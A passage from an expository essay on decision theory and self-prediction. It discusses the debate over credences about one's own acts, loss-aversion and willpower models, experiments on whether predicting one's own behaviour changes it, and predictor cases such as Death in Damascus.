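| Costs 4, pays 6 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 | Refuse and have the soup |
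| Costs 90, pays 100 | 0.90 | 12 | 6 | Bet and have the salad |
| Costs 1, pays 4 | 0.25 | 5 | 6 | Refuse and have the soup |

The first two bets, which are Rabinowicz's, have the same ratio of price to prize, yet Ann should take one and refuse the other. The last two conflict even more with the idea that her bets measure her beliefs. If they did, taking the bet that costs 90 would show that she is at least 90 percent confident of having the salad, and refusing the bet that costs 1 would show that she is at most 25 percent confident. In fact she takes a bet when it pays her enough to eat the salad, whatever she expected to eat before.

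Rabinowicz objects that premise 3 assumes Ann is sure she will have the salad if she bets on it. If she might bet 90 and then order the soup, the bet is worth taking only if she is about 94 percent sure of following through. She could be sure if she were certain of her own rationality, but then she would also be certain of having the soup when there is no bet, which contradicts the weak thesis. He repairs the argument by supposing only that the offer makes her more likely to have the salad, but then the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

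The repaired argument may also rule out predictions Ann makes about next week's lunch, since a bet today on what she will order would give her a reason to order it. One can avoid this by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, but she has no time to forget if she has to decide about the bet and the lunch together. Rabinowicz therefore accepts that people have no betting rates for the acts they are choosing among, but he rejects premise 1. Hájek rejects it too, using his own sleep as an example. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by it, he would lie awake worrying. That doesn't mean he has no opinion about whether he will sleep when there is no bet. This seems to me the right response, since a bet that changes someone's confidence doesn't show that they had none before.

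Rabinowicz also describes a betting arrangement that would work in principle. Ann agrees to either buy or sell a bet on the salad at a stated price, and the other party decides which. If the prize is 100 and her credence is 0.25, buying and selling are both fair at a price of 25. At a price of 40, she would lose 15 on average by buying and gain 15 by selling. If she judges the agreement by the worse of these two expectations, she accepts only at 25, which reveals her credence. Because she has no idea which side of the bet she will be on, the agreement gives her no extra motive to eat either dish. However, the method depends on this cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty, and under Levi's own rule she would refuse. Rabinowicz also admits that people rarely have so little idea of which side the other party will choose.

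### Levi's argument from the point of having principles

Levi's argument also uses bets, but it ends with a claim about the purpose of principles of choice. Suppose someone offers Ann a bet that pays 10 if she has the soup, her better option. She can combine either dish with taking or refusing the bet. At a price of 9.99, having the soup and taking the bet is worth 6.01, more than any other combination. She should therefore pay any price up to 10, so her betting rate for the soup is 1.

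1. If Ann's credences about her options are her betting rates, she is certain that she will choose a best option.
2. An act is available to a deliberating agent only if, for all she is certain of, she might perform it.
3. Only her best options are then available to her.
4. Principles of rational choice would then never rule out an available option, and would have no work to do.
5. Such principles must sometimes rule out an available option.
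6. Ann should therefore not have credences about her options that are also her betting rates.

Rabinowicz replies that Ann may want the soup and the bet together without wanting the bet by itself. Similarly, a motorist behind a slow car may be happy to swerve and accelerate together, but he won't want to accelerate if he is unsure whether he will also swerve. Levi answers that having the soup and taking the bet is a single option, fully under Ann's control, so she has no reason to doubt that both will happen if she chooses it. If she considered the bet by itself, she would be treating her lunch as something she doesn't control, and so she would not be deliberating about it.

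This answers the motorist example, but it makes the betting rate look even less like a degree of belief. Ann pays 9.99 because she can make sure of winning. If the two dishes were equally good, she would pay nearly 10 for a bet on either one and then eat that dish, though she can't be certain of both. Rabinowicz raised this difficulty, and Levi replied that in a tie, her bets settle only that she will have one dish or the other. Levi also says that his argument always assumed that credences equal betting rates. Without that assumption, people can have credences about their own acts without contradiction, but Levi thinks these credences have no purpose because they can't be used to calculate expected utilities.

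Hájek also questions the rest of the argument. A rational person may doubt that she will choose rationally, and even if she is sure of it, she may need time to work out which option is best. He thinks Levi uses "available" misleadingly, because Hájek can be certain that he will order red wine and still be able to order white.

### Are act credences useless?

Spohn has a simpler argument, which he told Rabinowicz is the one that makes the thesis so plausible.

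1. An agent chooses the act she likes most, given what she thinks will result from each.
2. How likely she is to perform an act makes no difference to how much she likes it.
3. A model of her decision should contain only beliefs and desires that show in her choices or preferences.
4. Her act credences show in neither, so the model should leave them out.

Rabinowicz asks why Ann should give up a harmless estimate when she still has the evidence for it. The estimate might even save her effort, since she needn't spend long considering a dish that looks unappealing and that she hardly ever orders. Her credences may also shift as she leans towards one option, and the shift may make another option look better. Spohn replied that these uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate rather than to decision theory. His reply is fair in the case of the dish.

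The argument is less convincing when Ann's choice is evidence about something she cares about. Under CDT, she compares the café and the park using her overall credence about where Ben is. That credence is tied to her credence about where she will go, so premise 2 fails for her. Hájek argues more generally that CDT seems to need act credences whenever an agent's acts are correlated with the facts that determine their results. He also quotes Edward Elliott's objection that a quantity may exist even if decision theory has no use for it. For instance, the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage does not use how much an agent would like rain for its own sake, but people still have preferences about the weather.

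### The appeal to agency

Apart from any argument about betting, many people find the thesis attractive because they feel that choosing freely and predicting one's choice require incompatible views of oneself. Hájek reconstructs an argument of this kind from Jennie Louise, who discussed it in 2009 without fully endorsing it.

1. Someone who deliberates assumes that she can act for reasons.
2. Someone who predicts her own act assumes that she is merely an object, moved by causes outside her control.
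3. Someone who does both at once therefore contradicts herself.

Premise 2 is doubtful. The waiter may predict Ann's lunch because he knows what reasons move her, and he can do this without thinking of her as an object. If he does not deny her agency by predicting her choice, it is unclear why she would deny it by making the same prediction herself.

Huw Price has defended the thesis by appealing to evidence instead. In a 2007 paper he held that the agent, from her own point of view, has no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else. She knows what she ordered on other days, and she may notice a slight leaning towards the salad that nobody else can detect. Price has also argued that the agent's authority over her own act overrides any prediction of it. To Hájek this seems a better reason for the waiter to lack a credence about Ann's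 choice than for Ann to lack one. But Price's point about authority could instead mean that Ann is free to set the evidence aside, which an opponent of the thesis can accept.

### Joyce on beliefs that cause without justifying

James Joyce accepts that a deliberating agent can predict her own choice. In a 2002 reply to Levi, which *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes at length, he argues that act credences, an agent's degrees of belief about what she will do, are indispensable to understanding free action. He distinguishes deciding to do something from doing it. If Ann regards her lunch as under her control, she is certain that she will have the salad if she decides to have it. Under this condition, which Joyce calls Efficacy, all her evidence about what she will eat comes through evidence about what she will decide.

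Joyce agrees with Velleman that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. Ann's growing confidence that she will decide on the salad is itself evidence that she will. Her confidence also depends on the merits of the two dishes, so if she notices that the salad comes with the cheese she likes, she becomes more confident of choosing it. Once she is certain that she will choose the salad, she has decided, and the belief helps cause her to order it. Joyce's account faces the objection that the belief creates its own support only after she has it, but it is less vulnerable than Velleman's because the cheese is already some evidence about what Ann will choose.

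Her prediction is still not a reason to have the salad. Joyce says that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always fallacious. Her reason for having the salad is how good it would be, while her belief explains how her preference leads to an order. Strictly, the belief that causes the order is about her decision, and her credence about the act follows from that belief through Efficacy. Joyce can therefore say that act credences explain nothing on their own and still call them compulsory.

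In a 2007 article, Joyce added that a free agent who is deliberating may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. If Ann has ordered the soup on nine of her last ten visits, she need not be 90 percent confident that she will order it today. Joyce calls this freedom evidential autonomy and, like Levi, limits it to the choice the agent is making now.

### Looking past the question to the menu

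Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. They start with Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by people's choices among bets. His method can't define act credences, because a bet on whether Ann will accept some other bet only adds to what she gets for accepting it. Ramsey treated her choice as something she makes true rather than discovers. Joyce describes her half-formed intention as a belief and Ramsey does not, but on both accounts she doesn't decide by weighing evidence about what she will do.

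To explain why, Liu and Price (*Heart of DARCness*, 2019) draw on the philosophers Roy Edgley and Richard Moran. If you ask someone whether she believes that it is raining, she normally thinks about the weather, not her own mind. Edgley called this transparency, because she looks straight through the question about her belief to what the belief is about. Similarly, if you ask Ann what she is going to have, she looks at the menu. Liu and Price imagine a bed and breakfast owner asking a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and whether he expects to order toast this morning. While he is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first. If the owner had asked what he expected to order tomorrow, he could have considered what he had ordered in the past.

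They also defend the gaps that trouble Hájek. Miss Marple was 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something new, and she is still working out what it means. Calling her 75 percent confident now would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. Such gaps appear whenever someone takes time to update her beliefs, so a gap during deliberation need not be a disaster for probability theory.

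The comparison works for the toast but not for Ann and Ben. Miss Marple can finish her thinking without knowing what she will conclude. Under CDT, Ann can't compare the café with the park until she has a credence about where Ben is, and that credence depends on where she expects to go herself. Liu and Price allow that a phone in her pocket might predict her choice from her past behaviour, but they say the prediction would not be her own, because the phone shares no responsibility for her decision. That may be right, but she could still learn something about Ben from the prediction, at least until her reaction to it made it out of date.

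### Resolutions that are hard to keep

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), grants Hájek most of his criticisms but thinks he overlooked the best version of the thesis because his examples, such as ordering red wine, take no willpower. She borrows a harder case from Berislav Marušić, in which someone is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only about 30 percent of her exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep a resolution to run it, she goes against her evidence, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely make it.

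Vavova compares her with a second runner, who never skips training but has a 30 percent chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to think of her training as the second thinks of the lottery, because whether she trains is up to her. She might cause her own failure by treating her training as outside her control. On Vavova's view, deliberation therefore "complicates" prediction without ruling it out. The record still matters, because a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid trying in a stressful month.

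Vavova is less sure what credence the runner should have. She suggests that it could be higher than 0.3 even if the objective chance is 0.3, because free agents are not bound by statistics about their decisions. But if the record is a good guide, a runner who bets on herself at worse odds than the record supports will lose money on average. Vavova also suggests that a record of past resolutions is weaker evidence than the known odds of a lottery. This is more plausible, but it would justify less certainty in either direction, not more optimism.

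Her example is also mostly about later choices, such as whether to go running on a wet morning in March. Levi accepts that people can predict such choices, as did Ramsey, who thought a person could ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" by regarding her future self as someone separate. The marathon example therefore raises a question about how to use an estimate of one's own conduct, but it does little to show that Ann can't make such an estimate about the lunch she is now choosing.

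### What a decision theory may use

This dispute determines whether a decision theory may use an agent's credences about her own acts to evaluate those acts. In Ann and Ben's case, EDT does not need such credences, because it uses only Ann's credences about Ben conditional on her own choice. Richard Jeffrey's original version of EDT did assign probabilities to acts, but Rabinowicz notes that one can take the conditional credences as basic and leave out the credences about acts, as Spohn had suggested.

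CDT does need them here, because it uses her overall credence about where Ben is. If the thesis is true, CDT gives her no recommendation. Levi accepts such results. He argues that the famous cases in which CDT disagrees with its rivals, many involving an accurate predictor, are not proper decision problems, because they require the agent to have probabilities for her own choice. The same objection would apply to Robert Aumann's work on equilibrium in games, which gives each player probabilities for their own choice.

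Joyce wants to keep CDT without using an act's probability to calculate that act's utility. This excludes the fallacy of doing something because one is likely to do it, but credences about acts can still affect utilities indirectly. Ann's expectation about what she will do is evidence about what Ben will do, so it affects the utility of her going to each place. The arguments from betting, futility and agency give no good reason to forbid this use. But a theory that permits it must specify which expectation Ann should use, because CDT's recommendation depends on it.

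## How expecting an action of oneself can lead to it

When Ann was choosing between the café and the park, what she expected to do mattered because it was evidence about Ben. An expectation can also influence a choice that involves nobody else. A shopper who expects to buy a coat may feel a loss if she comes home without it, which makes buying it more attractive. A smoker who expects one cigarette to lead to many more has a stronger reason to refuse it than one who expects to stop there. Economists have modelled the shopper's case, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie has built a theory of willpower around cases like the smoker's. Psychologists have also tested whether people become more likely to do something after predicting that they will.

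### Expectations that decide what counts as a loss

Most people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, which economists call loss aversion. Whether an outcome is a loss depends on what the person compares it with. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, assume that she compares it with what she recently expected. Her utility has two parts. Consumption utility is what the outcome is worth to her in itself, and gain-loss utility depends on how the outcome differs from her expectations.

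They also assume her expectations are rational, so she can't expect to do something she won't want to do when the time comes. If expecting to carry out a plan makes carrying it out her best choice, the plan is a personal equilibrium, a fixed point in her forecast of her own conduct.

Suppose a coat is worth v to Ann and costs x, in the same units. Gains have a weight of 1, so they add their value again on top of consumption utility, and losses count double. Ann assesses the coat and the money separately.

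1. If she expects to buy the coat and buys it, nothing surprises her and she gets v − x.
2. If she expects to buy it but doesn't, she gains the x that she expected to spend and loses a coat that she expected to own. She gets x − 2v.
3. She therefore buys if v − x is at least x − 2v, which means that x is at most 1.5v.
4. If she expects not to buy it and doesn't, she gets 0.
5. If she expects not to buy it but does, she gets v − x, plus a gain of v, minus a loss of 2x. The total is 2v − 3x.
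6. She therefore leaves without it if 2v − 3x is at most 0, which means that x is at least 2v/3.

Between 2v/3 and 1.5v, either expectation fulfils itself. If the coat is worth 60, this range runs from 40 to 90.

| Price | Expecting to buy: utility if she buys, if she doesn't | Expecting not to buy: utility if she buys, if she doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30, −90 | 30, 0 | She buys whatever she expected |
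| 50 | 10, −70 | −30, 0 | She does what she expected |
| 70 | −10, −50 | −90, 0 | She does what she expected |
| 100 | −40, −20 | −180, 0 | She doesn't buy, whatever she expected |

If Ann expected to buy the coat, she buys it at 70 even though that is 10 more than it is worth to her, because she would mind going without it more than overpaying. If she expected not to buy it, she turns it down at 50, even though it is worth 10 more than that to her. Loss aversion grows with the coat's value and price, unlike Velleman's desire for self-understanding, so it can influence the purchase of a house as much as that of a lunch.

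Ann may also be unsure whether she will buy. If she expects to buy with probability q, the highest price she will pay is v(2 + q)/(3 − q). For the coat worth 60, that price is 40 if q is 0, 60 if q is one half, and 90 if q is 1. Kőszegi and Rabin likewise show that the amount a consumer will pay rises with her expected probability of buying. At a price of 70, Ann buys if q is above about 0.69 and leaves if it is below. At exactly that probability she is indifferent, so buying with that probability is a third fixed point. It is unstable, like the 0.6 probability of a bank run, because a slightly higher expectation would make her buy for certain.

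Kőszegi and Rabin use a rule called preferred personal equilibrium to choose among several personal equilibria. Ann considers only the plans she would carry out if she expected to, and adopts the one that gives her the highest expected utility when she expects it. Buying the coat gives her v − x if she expected to buy it, and not buying gives her 0 if she expected not to, so she buys if the coat costs less than 60 and otherwise leaves it. When nothing is uncertain, she behaves under this rule as she would without loss aversion.

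This changes when the price is uncertain. Suppose the shop will charge 50 with probability 0.9 and 70 with probability 0.1, and Ann will find out which at the till. She would like to plan to buy at 50 and leave at 70, but she would not keep to that plan. She would expect to own the coat with probability 0.9, so leaving at 70 would bring her −63, while paying would bring her −54. Plans to buy at either price and never to buy are both consistent. She chooses the first because it is worth 6.2 on average and the second is worth 0, even though it carries a 0.1 chance of paying 70 for a coat worth 60 to her.

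The rule for choosing an equilibrium, unlike the rest of the model, assumes that Ann can settle on whichever consistent expectation suits her best, much as Velleman's diner may believe that she will have either the salad or the soup. If Ann's expectation comes from somewhere else, she may be stuck with a worse one. For example, if a friend tells her all week that she is bound to buy the coat, she could end up paying 70 for it, even when the price is certain. Realising her mistake at the till would not help, because her reference point is what she expected beforehand.

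### Willpower as a forecast about oneself

Ainslie's theory starts from the claim that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and then more and more slowly. A simple version divides the amount by 1 plus the delay in days. Suppose Ann can have 7 now, perhaps another hour in the bar, or 12 tomorrow, perhaps a clear head in the morning. The 12 is worth 12/2 = 6 to her now, so she takes the 7.

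Five days in advance, she would have chosen the larger reward, which is then worth 12/7, or about 1.71, compared with 7/6, or about 1.17, for the smaller one. She prefers the larger reward until about ten hours before the smaller one is available, then switches to the smaller one. If she faces the same choice every five days, she can therefore plan each time to wait and still give in.

The table gives the present values if she faces four such choices, the first of them today.

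| Day of the choice | Taking 7 | Waiting a day for 12 | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 1.71 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Total | 9.24 | 9.42 | 0.18 |

If Ann chooses for all four occasions together, she prefers to wait. Ainslie calls this choice bundling. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) describes it as treating a series of separate choices as one choice about the whole series, and says that economists had neglected it, though they have often modelled hyperbolic discounting and bargaining between a person's successive selves.

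Bundling works only because the discount curve flattens out. If each day's delay halved the value of a reward, 12 tomorrow would be worth 6 now, so a person would take 7 now instead. Every later pair would favor the smaller, earlier reward in the same proportion, so bundling any number of choices would not make waiting better. Ainslie (2012), in *"Eyes open" self-control*, therefore gives the high tails of hyperbolic curves an important part in the account. Because distant rewards keep much of their value, they increase what a person has at stake in cooperating with her later selves.

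But Ann can't choose for all four occasions today. She can choose only whether to wait now, and the later gains count in favour of waiting only to the extent that waiting now makes later waiting more likely. If waiting today raises the probability of waiting on each later occasion by r, she gives up 1 today and gains r × (0.55 + 0.36 + 0.27), or about 1.18r, from the later occasions. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if r is more than about 0.85. Her confidence that she will be patient later isn't enough, because if she is 95 percent sure of waiting on day 5 whatever she does tonight, r is 0 and she should stay in the bar.

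If Ann regards tonight as a test of whether she will ever be patient, she expects a lapse to ruin the whole series, so she waits, and her record then gives her grounds for the same expectation next time. If she regards tonight as an exception that doesn't count, she takes the 7. Either attitude can sustain itself with the same rewards and discounting. Ainslie describes the process as recursive self-prediction that forms self-enforcing contracts between a person's present and future selves. He sees no need for a separate faculty of will, and accepts that a unique set of preferences can't be predicted from the person's incentives alone.

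Such a contract can hold only if enough choices lie ahead. With only three, taking the 7 every time is worth 8.80 and waiting every time 8.71, so bundling fails even if today's choice completely settles the others. If Ann knows there will be exactly four, she can work out that by day 5 too little will be at stake for her to wait, which leaves her no reason to wait today. The theory therefore suits habits with no foreseeable last occasion, such as smoking and drinking. Bundling also works better over longer series, since with ten choices ahead, waiting has to raise the probability of later waiting by only about 0.48.

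### Causing later choices or only revealing them

The probability that Ann will wait later can depend on her choice today in two ways. Waiting today might cause her to wait later, because she gets into the habit or because the memory of managing it encourages her. Or her character might determine all of her choices, so that she can infer from today's choice what she will do later, although today's choice doesn't influence it.

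Suppose that half of the people like Ann wait 98 percent of the time and the other half wait 2 percent of the time, and that nothing they do changes which kind they are. If Ann waits today, she should assign a probability of about 0.96 to waiting on day 5. If she takes the 7, she should assign it about 0.04. The difference of 0.92 exceeds the required 0.85, but waiting today would not improve her later conduct. EDT would count the difference in favour of waiting and CDT would not. The same dispute arises in many cases that don't involve willpower.

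One way to separate the two is to imagine that Ann will forget tonight's choice by morning. Forgetting removes the choice's effect if it would have helped her later only by encouraging her, but if it only revealed her character, it correlates with her later choices just as strongly as before. Ainslie's contracts depend on encouragement, since on day 5 Ann looks at her record to judge whether she is likely to keep waiting. In the bar, though, she may find it hard to tell whether she fears becoming someone who gives in or finding out that she already is one.

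In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) explain how an act can affect later behavior by serving as evidence of a person's willpower. In their model, people don't know exactly how strong their willpower is, and they later forget the motives and feelings they had when they acted. They remember what they did, so they infer their willpower from it. A lapse lowers their confidence in their willpower, which weakens later self-restraint.

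Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Ann thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her willpower is strong, and that she would resist tonight's temptation with probability 0.9 if her willpower is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. She should then be 75 percent confident that her willpower is strong if she resists, and 12.5 percent confident if she gives in. If she will make the effort on day 5 only when she is at least half confident that her willpower is strong, tonight's choice determines whether she tries, even though it changes only her belief about her willpower and not the willpower itself.

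In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people with more self-confidence achieve more self-control, and earlier constraints from outside reduce self-control. The example suggests that constraints do this by keeping people from learning how strong their willpower is. If the bar had been closed tonight, Ann would have gone home whether her willpower was strong or weak, so she would still put the probability that it is strong at one half.

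They also use the model to explain why people keep some rules too rigidly, as in miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. A dieter might have an excellent reason to eat cake at her daughter's wedding. But if she will later remember eating it and forget how good the reason was, she has some reason to refuse. People can also protect their self-confidence by misremembering a lapse or blaming it on circumstances, which limits how well a rule can work.

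Ainslie's theory assumes that Ann discounts hyperbolically and faces a long series of similar choices, but it allows her to have a perfect memory. Bénabou and Tirole assume that she is unsure of her own willpower and remembers imperfectly why she acted. Their assumptions are plausible, and they explain why a single lapse should matter so much. In Ainslie's theory, a lapse matters because Ann thinks it does, and she could in principle stop thinking so.

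### Asking people to predict themselves

The psychologist Steven Sherman published the first experiments on whether predicting one's own action can lead to it in 1980. He asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request, and later made the request both to them and to others who had made no prediction. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) gives the results of his three experiments.

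| Request | Participants | Agreed without having predicted | Predicted that they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against their own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the American national anthem over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |

People who were asked to predict their own behaviour said they would be more charitable, and less willing to do something silly or insincere, than people who were not asked turned out to be. But after making these predictions, they behaved much more as they had predicted. Sherman called such errors of prediction "self-erasing". In the charity experiment, the error shrank but did not disappear. Predicting that they would help made people more likely to do so, but 48 percent predicted it and 31 percent helped.

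The next experiments concerned voting, where public records show who voted. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, telephoned 60 registered students at Ohio State University on the evening before the 1984 presidential election. The callers made sure everyone knew where and when to vote. They then asked 32 of the students, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes, and the callers asked each of them for the most important reason. According to the records, 81 percent of them voted, compared with 57 percent of the other 28. Some students claimed to have voted elsewhere, but the difference stayed between 23 and 25 percentage points however the researchers counted them.

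Such a large difference from one question would matter in any close election, but the evidence for it was thin. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level by the standard test, but not by a version that corrects for small samples. A parallel experiment with 62 unregistered students found that those who predicted whether they would register were somewhat more likely to register, but that difference could easily have been chance. The students who said they would vote also had to give a reason, and giving it may have influenced them more than the prediction did.

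In *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, an unpublished manuscript, Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988) tested whether asking members of the public in Seattle to predict if they would vote made them more likely to do so. It made no difference in the 1986 general election, when about 87 percent of the people they interviewed voted anyway. In a 1987 primary with lower turnout, they reached 451 people. Turnout was 40 percent among those asked for a prediction and 42 percent among those also asked for a reason, compared with 31 percent among those asked only whether they knew their polling place and 36 percent among those asked about a football game.

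Nearly all of this difference came from people who had voted in exactly three of the previous five elections. Among them, turnout was 55 and 64 percent in the two groups that made predictions and 31 and 36 percent in the two that did not. Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts something like this. If someone values voting at v and puts the trouble of it at x, her expectation affects whether she votes only when x is between 2v/3 and 1.5v. The value of x would mostly be below that range for habitual voters and above it for habitual abstainers. However, only 126 people had voted in exactly three of the five elections, and the researchers had not expected habitual abstainers to be unaffected.

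Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003), in *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout*, then repeated the 1984 experiment with a larger sample that was more like the American electorate, and found no evidence of an effect. According to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, callers telephoned 1,160 registered Democrats and Republicans in a New England town in the two days before the presidential primary of March 2000. They asked one group to predict whether they would vote, another to give a reason to vote, another to do both, and a control group only for demographic details. Turnout did not differ significantly between any of the groups. This held whether people had voted often, seldom or about half the time in the past, which counts against the pattern from Seattle.

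Nickerson and Rogers say in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* that the replication used identical procedures and a sample nearly ten times as large. The replication is therefore much better evidence about voters in general than the original. Both results might be right if students respond more strongly than other people, and a first presidential election may be unusual in other ways. But a study with 60 participants can easily produce a difference of 24 points when the real difference is small or zero.

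### How large is the effect?

Psychologists now use the term "question-behaviour effect" for any change in behaviour that results from asking about it, including asking about intentions, such as whether someone intends to exercise. In 1999, Spangenberg and Greenwald combined the 11 experiments they knew of and found an average correlation of 0.13 between making a prediction and acting on it. The average rose to 0.21 when they left out two large experiments that had found no effect. They had an explanation for each, such as the high turnout in 1986, but leaving out failures because one can explain them afterwards tends to make an effect look bigger than it is.

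*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), a much larger review, combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants and found similar results. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.30. If half of people would do something without being asked about it, an effect of this size means that about 61 percent would do it after being asked.

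That figure is probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish small studies that find nothing. Wood and colleagues found that less precise studies reported larger effects, which is the usual sign of this bias. They used trim and fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the less favourable side and adds them back. It added 18 studies and reduced the average effect to 0.15, equivalent to a rise from 50 percent to about 57 percent in the same example. The adjusted interval, from 0.08 to 0.21, still excludes zero. Trim and fill is a rough correction, since it assumes that unpublished results mirror the published ones.

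Wood and colleagues also found larger effects for behaviour that is easy or socially desirable, and larger effects among students. For risky or undesirable behaviour the average effect was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect was about as large in studies that measured behaviour objectively as in those that relied on participants' reports, so it isn't just people claiming to have done what they said they would.

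A second review, by Spangenberg and others, covered 104 studies and more than two million participants. UCI News' *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8* (2016), a release from the university where Spangenberg works, reports that asking about a behaviour can produce consistent and significant changes in it. The large number of participants doesn't make up for missing studies. Together with the review by Wood and colleagues, this review makes a small average effect likely, but neither makes a 24-point increase in turnout likely.

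### What else the question might do

These experiments randomly assigned whether people were asked a question, not what they expected to do, and the question can affect behavior in other ways than by changing expectations. If a caller asks Ann whether she will vote tomorrow, the call reminds her of the election, and she may want to make a good impression. These effects could explain the increase in turnout even if her credence that she will vote never changes.

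One explanation is that the question reminds her of her attitude to voting, and people act more consistently with attitudes that come to mind easily. This would explain why questions about desirable behaviour have larger effects, and why some studies found that questions discourage people who dislike the behaviour. It fits less well with effects that last up to a year, by which time the attitude should no longer be especially easy to recall.

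Spangenberg and his co-authors prefer to explain the effect by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's conduct conflicts with one's standards. For example, Ann says that she will vote, remembers that she didn't bother last time, and votes to relieve the discomfort. In one experiment that Wood and colleagues describe, an exercise that usually reduces dissonance also weakened the effect of the question. In another, people with a strong preference for consistency were no more affected than anyone else.

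Sherman suggested that people who predict an action imagine doing it, and that the imagined action comes to mind again when they have the chance to do it. Other psychologists added that people may take the ease of imagining an action as a sign that they are likely to do it, and that this belief may then make them more likely to do it. This second explanation does include a self-fulfilling belief, though people form the belief by misinterpreting how easily they imagined the action.

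Wood and colleagues looked for evidence of each explanation across their 116 tests and found little support for any. The effect was no larger where failing to act as predicted would be more uncomfortable, and it was smaller where the behaviour should have been easier to imagine. It was slightly larger where favourable attitudes should have come to mind more readily, but this accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the variation between studies. These comparisons are weak evidence because the original studies seldom measured such factors. For most comparisons, the researchers had to estimate how uncomfortable participants would have been or how easily they could have imagined acting.

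Some evidence suggests that prediction itself matters. Questions that asked for predictions had an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for questions about intentions. Velleman would not expect much of a difference, since for him an intention is already an expectation. But the two groups of studies also differ in their participants and in the behaviour they ask about, and when Wood and colleagues examined several features together, the difference between the two kinds of question was no longer clear.

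Three quarters of the habitual abstainers asked in Seattle said that they would vote, but those asked were hardly more likely to vote than abstainers whom nobody had asked. Spangenberg and Greenwald suspect that many of them knew they were unlikely to vote and said yes because it was the respectable answer. If so, a theory of self-fulfilling belief should predict no effect, because they never formed the belief. Reminders or dissonance would explain the result less well, since these people had heard about the election too, and the gap between their standards and their conduct was wider than anyone else's.

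An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell, described in a manuscript by Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues, comes closest to a test in which no answer is more respectable than another. Participants predicted how they would choose among three sequences of tones over 60 identical trials. Their predictions differed from the choices of people who had made none, and their later choices moved towards what they had predicted. No pattern of choices was obviously more admirable than another, so neither conscience nor a wish to impress easily explains the result. But participants might have remembered the pattern they had described and followed it as a convenient plan. To separate this explanation from an effect of the expectation itself, an experimenter would have to ask everyone the same question and then randomly vary how likely each person thought she was to act.

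## Choices that look better or worse as the agent expects to make them

Expecting to buy a coat changes how much Ann will mind going home without it. In other problems, she can infer from her expectation what someone who predicted her choice has probably already done, though the expectation changes neither her tastes nor anything around her. Under CDT, that inference alone can determine which option she should take.

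Suppose that yesterday a very reliable predictor prepared two boxes, A and B, and that Ann may take one of them. If he predicted that she would take A, he put 10 in A and nothing in B. If he predicted that she would take B, he put 4 in B and nothing in A.

| | He foresaw A | He foresaw B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann takes A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann takes B** | 0 | 4 |

Let p be Ann's credence that she will take A. For simplicity, suppose she is sure that the prediction is right, so p is also her credence that A contains 10. Under CDT, A is worth 10p to her and B is worth 4(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 2/7, or about 0.29.

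If Ann starts at p = 0.2, A is worth 2 and B is worth 3.2, so she leans towards B. Leaning towards B is evidence that she will take it, so p falls and A looks more likely to be empty. She ends up certain that she will take B, does so and gets 4. If she starts at p = 0.4, A is worth 4 and B is worth 2.4, so she leans towards A instead and gets 10. Either forecast fulfils itself, because it changes her opinion about what is in the boxes and she chooses based on that opinion.

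The predictor need not be infallible. If he is right 90 percent of the time whichever box Ann takes, the value of p above which A is better falls from 0.29 to about 0.23. If he is right less than five times in seven, A is better at every value of p, because even when Ann is certain that she will take B, the chance that he wrongly put 10 in A is more than 2/7.

Philosophers have discussed several such problems, including Brian Skyrms's benevolent demon case. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, describes a symmetrical one in which a fairy godmother has left a cake in Aleppo or Damascus, whichever she predicted the traveller would visit. The value of going to each city then equals the traveller's credence that she will go there. Gallow says CDT "demands your prediction" here. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use "Decision Dependence" for the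 more general claim that what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do.

### Death in Damascus and Newcomb's problem

A prediction can also harm the agent. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a man must spend tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has an appointment with him in one of these cities, which Death chose weeks ago by predicting, very reliably, where he would be. If surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, his payoffs are:

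| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
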